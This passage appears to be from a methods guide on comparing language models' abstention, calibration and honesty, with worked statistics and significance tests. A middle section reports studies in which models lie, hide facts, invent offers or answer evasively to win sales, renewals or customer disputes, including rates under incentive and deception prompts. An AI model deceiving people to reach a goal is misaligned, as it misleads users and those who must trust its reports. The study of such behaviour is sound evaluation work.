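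A low AUROC can still come from a badly chosen confidence score. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 image classifiers. They used 5,000 images to adjust how each classifier's outputs were turned into a confidence score, and 45,000 others to measure the result. The adjustment clearly helped 58 of the classifiers. One could not reach a risk of 2 percent at any coverage with its original score, but reached it at 55 percent coverage with the adjusted score, even though its answers had not changed.

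After the adjustment, ranking the classifiers by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. If language models behave similarly, a lower AURC will often show only that a model knows more. AUROC and forced-answer accuracy are therefore worth reporting separately.

### Estimating each model's knowledge boundary

To calculate the 40 percent in the first table, an evaluator needs a list of the questions each model doesn't know the answer to. The evaluator can estimate this list by asking each model every question several times, telling it never to abstain, and counting the right answers.

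Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used such a count in developing CASAL, a method for training models to decline questions they can't answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and classed it as known if at least seven were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong. They dropped the other questions. They reported how often the model attempted unknown questions and how often it refused known ones.

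Reporting refusal rates for both known and unknown questions shows whether a method makes a model more selective or only makes it refuse more often. CASAL cut attempts at unknown questions by roughly 30 to 40 percent. On TriviaQA, the model refused 7.9 percent of known questions before CASAL training and 7.3 percent afterward, a difference well within the margin of error. A standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies raised refusals of known questions to 14.4 percent.

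Repeated answers matter because a single forced answer can be a lucky guess, and the model that knows less makes more lucky guesses. Suppose the questions had been multiple choice with four options. A would correctly guess about 75 of the 300 answers it didn't know, and B about 150 of 600. If the evaluator counted these questions as known, A would seem to answer 90 percent of the questions it knows and B 80 percent, although both actually answer 95 percent.

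Cut-offs also exclude the questions where it is hardest to decide whether to answer. If a model gets a question right half the time, an evaluator who draws ten samples will class it as known in 17 percent of cases, class it as unknown in 17 percent, and drop it in the other 66 percent. A model with many such questions will have more of its test dropped, so evaluators should report the number of dropped questions with the results.

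A weighted count can include every question. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability that a model's true accuracy on a question is below a threshold, given its right and wrong samples. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so C right answers and W wrong ones give a Beta(1 + C, 1 + W) distribution. With six right, four wrong and a threshold of 0.5, the probability is 27 percent. The paper uses this probability to set rewards in training, but an evaluator could use it to count this question as 0.27 of an unknown question and 0.73 of a known one.

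The answer rates should come from a separate run, because a sample that helped classify a question as known is more likely than average to be right. Forcing ten answers to each of 1,000 questions adds 10,000 replies per model. The method also fails if a model ignores the instruction to answer.

A simpler option is to write questions whose answers no model can know. In *Know2Guess*, Meng and colleagues included questions about invented names and questions that omit necessary information. Qwen3-8B declined all of these, but it also declined 36 percent of the ordinary questions. Qwen3.5-9B struck a much better balance, declining 92 percent of the unanswerable questions and 6 percent of the ordinary ones.

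These rates don't replace an estimate of the boundary. Qwen3-8B answered only 34 percent of the ordinary questions correctly, so it may not have known the answers to many of those it declined. The invented questions also had a recognizable style. A simple classifier using only words and letter sequences separated them from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.98. A model could decline the invented questions because of their wording and still guess when asked about real facts it doesn't know.

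### How prompts and sampling move the boundary

A model's knowledge boundary depends on the prompt and the sampling setting. In the earlier voting example, a single draw is right 40 percent of the time, and each wrong answer is less common than the right one. If the answers are single tokens, greedy decoding always gives the right one, so the model seems to know it. But under the seven-out-of-ten rule, the question would count as known only 5 percent of the time and as unknown 38 percent of the time.

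Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, asked four open models 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures. Every model's accuracy tended to fall as the temperature rose, so each seemed to know fewer answers. For three of the four models, confidence was about as informative about correctness at a temperature of 1.0 as at 0.3.

Prompts can also shift the boundary. When Meng and colleagues changed only the form of the prompt, Llama 3 8B's overall score moved by up to 16 points. In the logic puzzles from Ling and colleagues, a separate program read the reasoning that models had written before choosing "Unknown" and found the correct conclusion in 41 percent of cases. That program was unreliable, missing the right label in about a third of cases even when the prompt had no "Unknown" option. Still, the models had probably already worked out an answer in some of the cases where they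 abstained.

An abstention is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. The *CalibraRL* paper tested Llama 3 8B on search-engine questions with supporting documents. On questions where the model replied "I don't know", its accuracy on further attempts ranged from very low to nearly perfect. The run that estimates the boundary of a model's knowledge should use the same documents, reasoning effort and system prompt as the run under comparison, except for an added instruction to always answer.

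Dividing questions into known and unknown also groups ignorance with false belief. A model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it in all ten samples with high confidence. Wu and colleagues tested 24 models separately for missing knowledge and wrong knowledge, and the models' rankings on the two tests were only moderately correlated, at 0.46. Two models with the same number of unknown questions may therefore have very different chances of recognizing them.

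### A natural match in KGHaluBench

Two models sometimes have similar results on the questions they answer, which seems to avoid the need for adjustment, and *KGHaluBench* reports such a pair. Its questions ask for a short overview of a person, place or work, with three specific facts. A program first checks whether the reply resembles a description of the right subject, and if so classes it as aligned. A reply that fails counts as a hallucination unless it is an abstention.

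| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, share of all replies | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Abstained, share of all replies | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated, share of all replies | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Hallucinated, share of replies that were not abstentions | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Hallucinated, share of replies that were not aligned | 49.0% | 95.9% |

Llama's hallucination rate over all replies is about half Gemma's at the same alignment. The paper treats the equal alignment as evidence that the models have equally broad knowledge, and attributes the difference in hallucination rates to abstention. The models were also about equally reliable on details, since roughly half the requested facts were wrong in each model's aligned replies.

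But equal alignment shows equal knowledge only if Llama knew nothing about the subjects it declined. If forced to answer, Llama might have been aligned on anywhere from 38.8 to 70.0 percent of the questions, while Gemma could not have exceeded 41.3 percent. If Llama did as well on the declined questions as on the others, it would reach 56 percent, which would mean that it knew more than Gemma and had been declining at random. A forced-answer run would show which explanation is closer.

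The match is also approximate. Each model received 1,500 questions, so sampling alone gives the difference in alignment a standard error of about 1.8 points. The program that judges alignment matched human judgments 79 percent of the time, and it can count a long, vague reply about roughly the right subject as aligned. But errors of this size could not explain why Gemma almost never abstained while Llama often did.

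### Shared questions and difficulty weights

An evaluator can match the models' knowledge by keeping only the questions that both know and those that neither knows. Suppose A knows everything that B knows, which leaves 400 questions that both know and 300 that neither knows. If the models have the same answering habits on every question, each gives 380 right answers and 120 wrong ones, and the difference between them disappears.

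The shared set leaves out the 300 questions that only A knows. These are probably the easier part of what B doesn't know, so the shared set tests B only on the most obscure questions it can't answer. If B recognizes that it doesn't know an answer more readily when the question is obscure than when it sounds familiar, it will look more cautious than it is. Adding more models also shrinks the shared set, which can change the result for a pair already being compared.

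Weighting by difficulty keeps every question. It can change even the share of unknown questions answered wrongly, because the questions one model doesn't know may be harder than those the other doesn't know. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and both models answer 60 percent of the easy questions they don't know and 20 percent of the hard questions they don't know.

| | Model A | Model B |
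|---|---|---|
| Easy unknown questions, and wrong answers to them | 50, 30 | 180, 108 |
| Hard unknown questions, and wrong answers to them | 250, 50 | 420, 84 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all unknown questions | 27% | 32% |
| The same, with easy and hard weighted equally | 40% | 40% |

Without weights, B seems more prone to guess than A, although the two behave identically at each level of difficulty. Equal weights remove this difference but make A's result less precise, because it then depends heavily on only 50 easy questions.

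The harder problem is measuring difficulty. *KGHaluBench* estimates it from signs of a subject's popularity, such as page views and the number of links, and from how well models did on each type of fact. It then scales accuracy up if a test is harder than average and down if it is easier. This corrects for differences between sets of questions, but not for differences between models. A question about a Korean singer may be easy for a model trained on a lot of Korean text and hard for another, so no single difficulty weight suits both.

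### Questions written to defeat one model

The choice of questions can create a difference in knowledge between models that doesn't exist on other questions. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the question writers for SimpleQA saw replies to each question from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. They had to replace the question if none of the four replies was wrong.

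Suppose all four replies used by such a rule come from one model. The model has a 95 percent chance of being right on each question in half of a large pool and a 20 percent chance on each question in the other half, and its other replies are all wrong. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 57.5 percent. The rule keeps only 19 percent of the easier half, because the model usually gets all four replies right, and nearly all of the harder half. The model's accuracy on the remaining questions is 32 percent. A second model with the same overall accuracy, but with strengths unrelated to the first model's, would still score 57.5 percent on them.

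Many of the same questions are hard for different models, so the bias is smaller in practice. It is probably greatest for GPT-4 itself and for models with similar training data. Nobody can correct for it from the published scores, because the discarded questions are missing.

The rule can also distort the answer rate on unknown questions, because it requires a wrong reply, not just an abstention. Suppose a model always declines half of the questions it doesn't know and always answers the other half wrongly. The rule would discard every question the model declined, raising its answer rate on the remaining unknown questions from 50 to 100 percent.

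It is safer to choose questions without looking at any model's replies. *KGHaluBench* draws its subjects at random from Wikidata, with extra weight on the less common types. If a benchmark must leave out easy questions, the test for "easy" should use models that are outside the comparison and come from several laboratories. Repeating the comparison on a second set of questions, chosen differently, helps show how much the result depends on the selection.

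### Sensitivity and the bar for answering

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers another way to separate habits from ability. Applied to abstention, it needs two rates: the share of known questions that a model answers, H, and the share of unknown questions that it answers, F. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the standard formulas:

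d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

Here z converts a share to a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model separates the two kinds of question, and c measures its threshold for answering. A and B both have H = 0.95 and F = 0.40, so z(H) is 1.64 and z(F) is −0.25. Both models therefore have a d′ of 1.90 and a c of −0.70, and the negative c means that both lean towards answering.

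With the same sensitivity and a neutral bar, c = 0, each model would answer 83 percent of the questions it knows and 17 percent of those it doesn't. B's wrong answers would fall from 240 to about 103, and its right answers would fall by about 49. B could therefore make fewer errors than A makes now without learning any new facts.

The formulas assume that confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for known and unknown questions. Cacioli checked the same assumption for right and wrong answers and found that the spreads often differ. For Mistral 7B, the published curve implies a d′ of 1.06 at a threshold that passes 40 percent of the wrong answers, and 1.37 at one that passes 5 percent. The model and its confidence scores are the same in both cases, so a d′ from one operating point still depends partly on the threshold. Comparing d′ at several thresholds, or using AUROC, is better.

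Servajean and Servajean also measured whether a prompt can shift a model's threshold for giving an answer. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium sorted sentences into two groups, for example positive or negative in tone, while the prompt named one of the two answers as risky. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, as did the other models in most cases. But in some tasks GPT-5's d′ also changed, by 18 to 41 percent, so the prompt also affected how well it distinguished the two groups.

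Those tasks also show why AUROC isn't fully independent of ability. When a sentence gives a model strong evidence, the model is more likely to be right and can also tell more easily that it is right. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′ for the task itself.

A measure called meta-d′ allows for differences in how much models know. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ shows how much of the available evidence the ratings reflect, with 1 meaning all of it. The three models had ratios between about 0.65 and 0.90. Mistral Medium on one task had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek-V3.2 on another.

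*Rescaling confidence* (2026) also applies meta-d′ to language models, to study how the design of a confidence scale affects the ratings. But the measure requires a choice between two answers, which an open factual question doesn't offer. Cacioli points out that if "right" and "wrong" are treated as the two options, meta-d′ and d′ are computed from the same table of results, which forces their ratio close to 1. Servajean and Servajean accept that this use fits the measure's assumptions poorly, though they prefer meta-d′ wherever it applies.

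For open questions, Cacioli divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. The result is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines correctness. This measure also depends somewhat on how much a model knows. A and B have identical habits, but A gets 0.29 and B gets 0.27 if we use the decision to answer as the confidence score and knowing the answer as a stand-in for correctness.

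| Model, trivia questions | Accuracy | Information measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The information measure and AUROC rank these models identically, so the simpler measure would have been enough here. At 50 percent coverage, withholding the least confident answers raised the base Llama's accuracy by 26 percentage points and Gemma's by 17. Gemma was still more accurate, at 80 percent against Llama's 74, because it knew more to begin with.

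An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which less accurate models had more informative confidence. Much of that pattern came from the grader, which often rejected right answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53 percent of one model's right answers and 26 percent of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points and it fell from first to third on the information measure. The inverse relationship weakened on the trivia questions and vanished on the search-engine questions. A grading error can therefore look like a difference in self-knowledge, and adjusting for accuracy will not remove it.

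### Whether the cause of an error matters

For someone choosing between these two models for questions like those in the test, A is the better choice. It gives more right answers than B and fewer false ones (12 per 100 questions, compared with 24), so it is better at any error penalty. A false answer does the user the same harm whether it came from ignorance or from a low threshold for answering, so an adjusted rate that is equal for both models would be a poor guide to this choice.

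The cause of a difference in error rates matters when the questions change. Suppose model D, like B, knows 400 of the 1,000 questions, but answers only 25 percent of those it doesn't know. D gives 150 wrong answers, and A gives 120. Now suppose each model knows only 100 of 1,000 questions in a specialized field, and still answers the same share of those it doesn't know. A would give 360 wrong answers and D would give 225, so the model with the lower error rate on the original test would have the higher one in this field.

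A model's answer rate on unknown questions may differ between fields. Cacioli found that confidence was less informative about science and technology than about any other subject for all four models. Gemma's confidence scored 0.079 on this measure for science and technology and 0.275 for popular culture. The answer rate should therefore be measured on questions from the field being studied, and even 200 of these may be a better guide than 5,000 general ones.

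The cause of a model's errors also determines how to reduce them. Requiring more confidence before answering would remove many of B's errors and lose few correct answers, while a model that already declines nearly everything it doesn't know can improve only by learning more or by searching for the answer. Showing that one model is more honest than another, or that a training method taught a model to recognize its limits, also requires the rates on known and unknown questions.

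Reporting k, the share of questions a model knows, together with H and F serves both purposes. For any mix of questions, the expected error rate is (1 − k) × F and the expected accuracy is k × H. A reader who expects a model to know half of their questions can set k = 0.5, which for A gives an expected error rate of 20 percent and accuracy of 47.5 percent.

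## Comparing models when a false or vague reply would help the task

In the comparisons so far, a model gained nothing by giving an answer it could have recognized as false. When a model has to sell a house or defend a company's record, a lie or a reply too vague to be wrong may help it succeed. Comparing models on such tasks requires measuring both truthfulness and success at the task, and a prompt can raise one while lowering the other.

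### From "no comment" to steering

*TruthfulQA* (2021), an early benchmark with two scores of this kind, tests whether models repeat falsehoods common in human writing. It scores truthfulness and informativeness separately because a model that replies "no comment" to every question makes no false statements but is useless. Different prompts made the same model more truthful and less informative, or the reverse.

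*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used a continuous setting instead of prompts. The method finds a direction in a model's internal activity associated with correct statements, then shifts the activity in that direction while the model writes. The setting is the strength of the shift, and increasing it traced a curve of truthfulness against helpfulness for a single model.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) applied a similar method to a sales agent. The agent spent three rounds trying to sell a simulated buyer a product with known flaws, and received separate scores for honesty and sales. Different personality prompts gave a range of operating points, the best of which formed a frontier. Steering the agent towards honesty reduced its sales somewhat, but generally gave better combinations of the two scores than the prompts did. The model could therefore do better than the results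 from prompts alone suggested.

Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models. A strength of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in different models, so an evaluator should match two steered models on honesty or success rather than on strength.

Where steering is possible, it can have a much larger effect than an instruction to be honest. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) tested a Llama model that had been told to lie. The model made clear false claims on 68.4 percent of questions, compared with 55.7 percent with an added honesty prompt and 32.4 percent with the best of 15 steering settings.

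### Scenarios that set a goal against the truth

*AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contains 60 scenarios in which a model has information that would hurt its chances of reaching a goal if disclosed. In one, the model represents an apartment complex and has to persuade tenants to renew their leases during a noisy renovation they don't know about. The prompt gives one reason to hide the renovation and one reason to disclose it. GPT-4o plays a tenant who is sensitive to noise and asks for a yes or no answer.

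A second copy of GPT-4o then classifies the conversation as truthful, a partial lie (hiding or dodging the fact) or a falsification. A separate GPT-4 judge scores how well the model achieved its goal. By default, the six models had average goal scores between 61 and 75 out of 100, but none was truthful in more than 41 percent of conversations.

Su and colleagues then added an instruction to put honesty first or, in other runs, to give false information. In scenarios with a concrete gain, such as a sale, the honesty instruction raised GPT-4o's truthful share from 37.5 to 85 percent and lowered its goal score from 69 to 56. The instruction to lie raised the model's falsification rate from 13 to 53 percent and its goal score to 80.

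Models did not always get lower goal scores when they were more truthful. In scenarios about sparing someone's feelings, GPT-4o's goal score stayed between 86 and 88 under all three prompts, while its truthful share ranged from 22 to 73 percent. In scenarios about protecting an organization's image, the honesty instruction raised Llama 3 70B's truthful share from 5 to 43 percent and its goal score from 61 to 70.

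The scenario text matters as much as the instruction. When Su and colleagues deleted only the stated reason to lie, GPT-4o's truthfulness rate in the concrete-gain scenarios rose to 70 percent. The same model can therefore have very different truthfulness rates on two benchmarks because one states the reason to lie more openly.

### Two models under three prompts

Two of the models in *AI-LieDar* show how default prompts can mislead. The table gives their results in the concrete-gain scenarios.

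| Model and prompt | Goal score | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, default | 72.5 | 32.5% | 13.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, default | 71.3 | 6.7% | 39.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5, told to be honest | 69.8 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to be honest | 60.7 | 63.3% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie | 70.7 | 11.7% | 18.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to lie | 82.0 | 3.3% | 13.3% | 83.3% |

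With the default prompt, GPT-3.5 dominates Llama on goal score and truthful share. With the honesty prompt, Llama is more truthful but has a lower goal score, so neither model dominates. Someone who needs at least 60 percent of conversations to be truthful could use only Llama.

Mixing two prompts at random, as in the earlier comparison at matched coverage, makes it possible to compare the models at equal truthfulness. If Llama got the honesty prompt in 49 percent of conversations and the lying prompt in the rest, its truthful share would be 32.5 percent, the same as GPT-3.5's default. Its goal score would be 71.6, less than a point below GPT-3.5's. Most of the 26-point gap in truthfulness therefore comes from Llama's default operating point. A mix with the same truthful share as Llama's default, 6.7 percent, would have a goal score of about 81, compared with 71 for the default.

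The comparison also depends on how truthfulness is measured. The two models have the same falsification rate by default, so the difference in their truthful shares comes entirely from partial lies. A user who objects only to outright falsehoods would rate the models equal by default and prefer Llama under the honesty prompt.

The published rates are consistent with about 60 conversations per model under each added instruction. At that sample size, Llama's 17-point lead in truthful share under the honesty prompt has a standard error of about 9 points.

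### Telling a lie from a mistake

In *AI-LieDar*, the prompt gives the model the fact it might hide. When a model relies on what it learned in training, a false statement may be a mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish lies from mistakes by asking for the same fact with and without pressure.

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for example in a press statement for an employer.
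2. Neutral prompts ask for the same fact three times. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions provide a further check.
3. A judge model converts each reply to a definite value, such as "yes" or "11.4 percent", or records that it has none.
4. A program compares the values. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the model lied. If the belief contradicts the true answer, the model was mistaken.

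A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief count as neither honest replies nor lies. The table shows four of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies among honest and lying cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
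| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest lie rate of any model Ren and colleagues tested, mainly because it seldom has both a consistent belief and a clear statement to compare. The same distortion put MiniCPM5-1B first on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have similar lie rates, but Claude tells the truth more than twice as often.

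The headline honesty score in MASK is 100 minus the lie rate, so a model can improve it by replying evasively instead of lying. A system prompt asking for honest and truthful replies raised this score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty on MASK from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent. The starting figure is close to the 55.1 percent implied by Ren and colleagues' lie rate for this model, and far above the 24.7 percent of cases in which they found it explicitly honest. This suggests that the paper's honesty figures also include evasive replies, so part of the gain may come from vagueness.

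*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar check to 18 newer models acting as customer-service agents. Each model must first identify what the company owes a customer, with no customer present. It then talks to a simulated customer under one of several prompts. One prompt gives the model a business reason to deny the claim but doesn't mention lying, and another tells it to deny the claim and invent an explanation. The table shows how often six of the models lied, averaged over three levels of customer trust.

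| Model | Business incentive only | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and MiniMax-M2.7 are 2 points apart under the incentive and 47 points apart under the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 41 points apart under the incentive and almost equal under the instruction. A company worried about its own agents lying unprompted needs the incentive column, and one worried about misuse needs the instruction column. The instruction also came with a deceptive role and worked examples, so it doesn't explain the difference between columns by itself.

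### Prompts in place of a threshold

Varying a confidence threshold produces an abstention curve, but these tasks have no equivalent threshold, because a model that lies to make a sale may have high confidence in the true answer. The available settings are mostly separate prompts, with no measurements between them.

A graded set of prompts can partly substitute for a full curve. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tests whether models admit to being AI. Its prompts progress from a simple human persona to an order never to break character, and then to an order never to admit being an AI. Each level has five wordings, which helps separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of the phrasing.

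A general appeal to honesty can be a poor choice for the honest end of such a set. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that specific permission to disclose being an AI worked better than a general honesty instruction. In a workplace simulation in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), 30 of 100 agents made false claims when told never to lie, compared with 28 of 100 without that instruction.

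Rankings can also change with the kind of lie that would help with a task. Taraz and colleagues found no deception by 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents when they had to come up with their own reasons for avoiding a task. But when GPT-5.6 Sol could use a movable appointment as an excuse, it did so in 8 of 10 runs. All the Kimi K3 agents deceived in the first setting, but the model rarely used the excuse in the second. The second setting had stricter confidentiality rules, which may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's change.

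### Judging success

Another model often judges whether the task succeeded. In *AI-LieDar*, the judge's goal ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71, close to the 0.78 between human raters. However, when the prompt demanded honesty, the judge tended to treat honesty as part of the goal, so Su and colleagues had to change how they presented the goal. Otherwise, the measures of success and truthfulness would have partly overlapped.

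A judge can also credit a success that rests on invented facts. Su and colleagues present one apartment conversation as both truthful and successful, because the agent admits the construction and the tenant moves towards renewing. The agent persuades the tenant by offering three specific vacant apartments and a 10 percent discount, none of which appear in its instructions. Their definition of truthfulness covers only the information given to the agent, so these inventions don't count as untruthful.

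In the customer-service benchmark, a program determines the outcome from the agent's final action, so scoring it doesn't require an opinion. But whether a lie succeeds still depends on the simulated customer. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, about 18 percent of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58 percent with trusting ones, although the models lied equally often to both.

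Prices are even more objective, but they can be uninformative depending on how models are paired. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain against copies of themselves. Average honesty ranged from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B on a scale from 0 to 4, while average profit was nearly identical. The similar profits don't show that lying is unprofitable, because when both sides are the same model and almost always reach a deal, their average profit has to be about half of the available gain. *PieArena* (2026), which compared the two sides' lie rates within each negotiation, found that one extra lie per message was associated with a 3.2-point larger share of the gain. Testing each model against the same fixed opponents would let average profit vary between models.

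### When an honest failure is the right outcome

On factual questions, an abstention at least leaves the user free to look elsewhere for an answer. When honesty conflicts with the task, failing at the task may be the best thing a model can do. For example, an honest agent should lose a lease renewal if the tenant can't tolerate the noise.

Taraz and colleagues simulate this conflict. Two employees each privately refuse to work with a colleague who has harassed them, but one of them has to. When others ask for a reason, an employee's AI agent can lie, reveal the secret, decline to explain, or give in and accept the assignment. Declining is honest and protects the secret, but it usually leaves the work unassigned. Giving in completes the assignment but goes against the interests of the person the agent represents. Only 16 of 70 runs with open models ended in a valid assignment, and ranking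 models by how often they reached one would reward those whose agents gave in.

Separate averages for truthfulness and success can hide whether a model succeeds by lying. Suppose two models are each truthful in 50 of 100 conversations and each reach the goal in 50. One may succeed only when it tells the truth, and the other only when it lies. Counting the conversations in each of the four combinations of truthfulness and success distinguishes the two models. It also separates failures in which the model told the truth from failures in which it lied.

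## Testing whether one model dominates another

Every rate in a comparison comes from a finite set of questions, and another set of the same kind would have given different rates. Luck alone therefore often gives one of two equally good models more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. On a chart with wrong answers on the horizontal axis and correct answers on the vertical one, that model's point lies above and to the left of the other's, so it looks dominant.

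If luck affected the two counts independently, one of two equally good models would lead on both about half the time. But the leads tend to be positively correlated, because a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong counts towards both. In the example below, the correlation is 0.55, so one of two equally good models would seem to dominate the other about 69 percent of the time.

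### Two different claims

Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | B correct | B wrong | B abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 300 | 60 | 50 | 410 |
| A wrong | 40 | 150 | 30 | 220 |
| A abstains | 40 | 40 | 290 | 370 |
| Total | 380 | 250 | 370 | 1,000 |

A has 30 more correct answers than B and 30 fewer wrong ones, so both models have the same coverage, 63 percent. A's risk is 34.9 percent and B's is 39.7 percent. These results might support the claim that A gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, but they can't support the claim that A has both higher coverage and lower risk, because the measured coverage is the same.

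A model with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones always has lower risk, but its coverage can be higher or lower. A model with higher coverage and lower risk always has more correct answers, but it may also have more wrong ones. Model P in the earlier example did have more wrong answers, so model Q would score higher at any error penalty above 9. Only a model with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones is better at every penalty, so it is usually more useful to test for that than for higher coverage and lower risk.

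### The test for two points

Only the questions on which the models differ help to decide which is better. A alone got 110 questions right, and B alone got 80 right. If the models were equally accurate, these 190 questions would split evenly on average, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √190, or 13.8. McNemar's test divides the observed difference by that figure:

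z = (110 − 80) / √(110 + 80) = 2.18.

For wrong answers, A alone was wrong on 70 questions and B alone on 100, so

z = (100 − 70) / √(100 + 70) = 2.30.

A one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the null hypothesis when z is above 1.645. Both tests reject it, with p-values of 1.5 and 1.1 percent, so the data support the claim that A gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

Testing whether one model dominates another doesn't require lowering the 5 percent level for each test. Statisticians often lower it when they run several tests, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, explains why no correction is needed here, using the example of an upholstery fabric that must meet standards for strength, colorfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property at the 5 percent level and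 accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

The same argument works for models. If A is in fact no more accurate than B, someone can declare dominance only if the accuracy test rejects by mistake, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring the error-rate test to reject as well cannot make that mistake more likely. The same reasoning applies if A's error rate is in fact no lower than B's. The rule that both tests must reject is now known as the intersection-union principle.

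Berger also proved that the chance of a false claim can come arbitrarily close to 5 percent. This happens when a model only ties on one measure and is far ahead on the other. In less extreme cases the test is stricter than it needs to be. If A and B were identical, with the correlation above, the test would declare A dominant only about 1.4 percent of the time.

Pareto dominance also allows a tie on one measure, but no finite test can prove an exact tie. An evaluator can instead choose a margin beforehand and show that A is worse by no more than that. Moon did this with a margin of 2 percentage points when testing whether training had reduced a model's knowledge. In the example, each model answered 80 questions that the other declined, so the one-sided 95 percent lower limit for A's coverage is 2.1 points below B's. A's coverage would therefore count as similar with a margin of 3 points but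 narrowly fail with a margin of 2. A's risk is lower than B's, with a z of about 2.5.

### Power and sample size

Requiring two rejections makes it easier to miss a real difference. If the true rates were those in the table, then on a new set of 1,000 questions the accuracy test would reject 70 percent of the time and the error-rate test 74 percent, but both would reject only about 59 percent of the time. Failing to find dominance in one study is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

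The number of questions needed for one test is approximately

n = (1.645 + z<sub>power</sub>)² × d / δ².

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one model produces the outcome being measured, and δ is the true lead. For 90 percent power, z<sub>power</sub> is 1.28. If each test has at least 90 percent power, both tests will reject at least 80 percent of the time, whatever the correlation between them. The following numbers assume that d is 19 percent for both measures.

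| True lead on both measures | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 16,300 |
| 2 points | 4,100 |
| 3 points | 1,800 |
| 5 points | 650 |

SimpleQA's 4,326 questions are enough to detect leads of about 2 points. The number of questions needed depends mostly on the smaller lead. If model A were 10 points ahead on error rate but only 1 point ahead on accuracy, the test would still need almost 12,000 questions to reach 80 percent power.

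Much of the tests' statistical power comes from testing both models on the same questions. If an evaluator analyzed the example as two separate sets of 1,000 questions, z would fall to 1.37 for correct answers and 1.58 for wrong ones, and neither test would reject its null hypothesis.

More elaborate tests can recover some of the lost power. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs a test for normally distributed data that has the same false-alarm rate as Berger's simple rule and more power in every case. But under fairly general conditions, the simple rule is the most powerful test in which better results for A can never undo a finding that A dominates. The more powerful test must therefore sometimes allow better results for A to undo that finding, which would be hard to defend in a comparison of models.

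### Bootstrap and permutation tests

A paired bootstrap gives nearly the same result without the formula, and it also works for risk, which is a ratio of two counts.

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000, with replacement, keeping both models' grades for each question together.
2. Calculate A's lead on correct answers and its lead on wrong answers.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Find the 5th percentile of each lead. The data support dominance if both are above zero.

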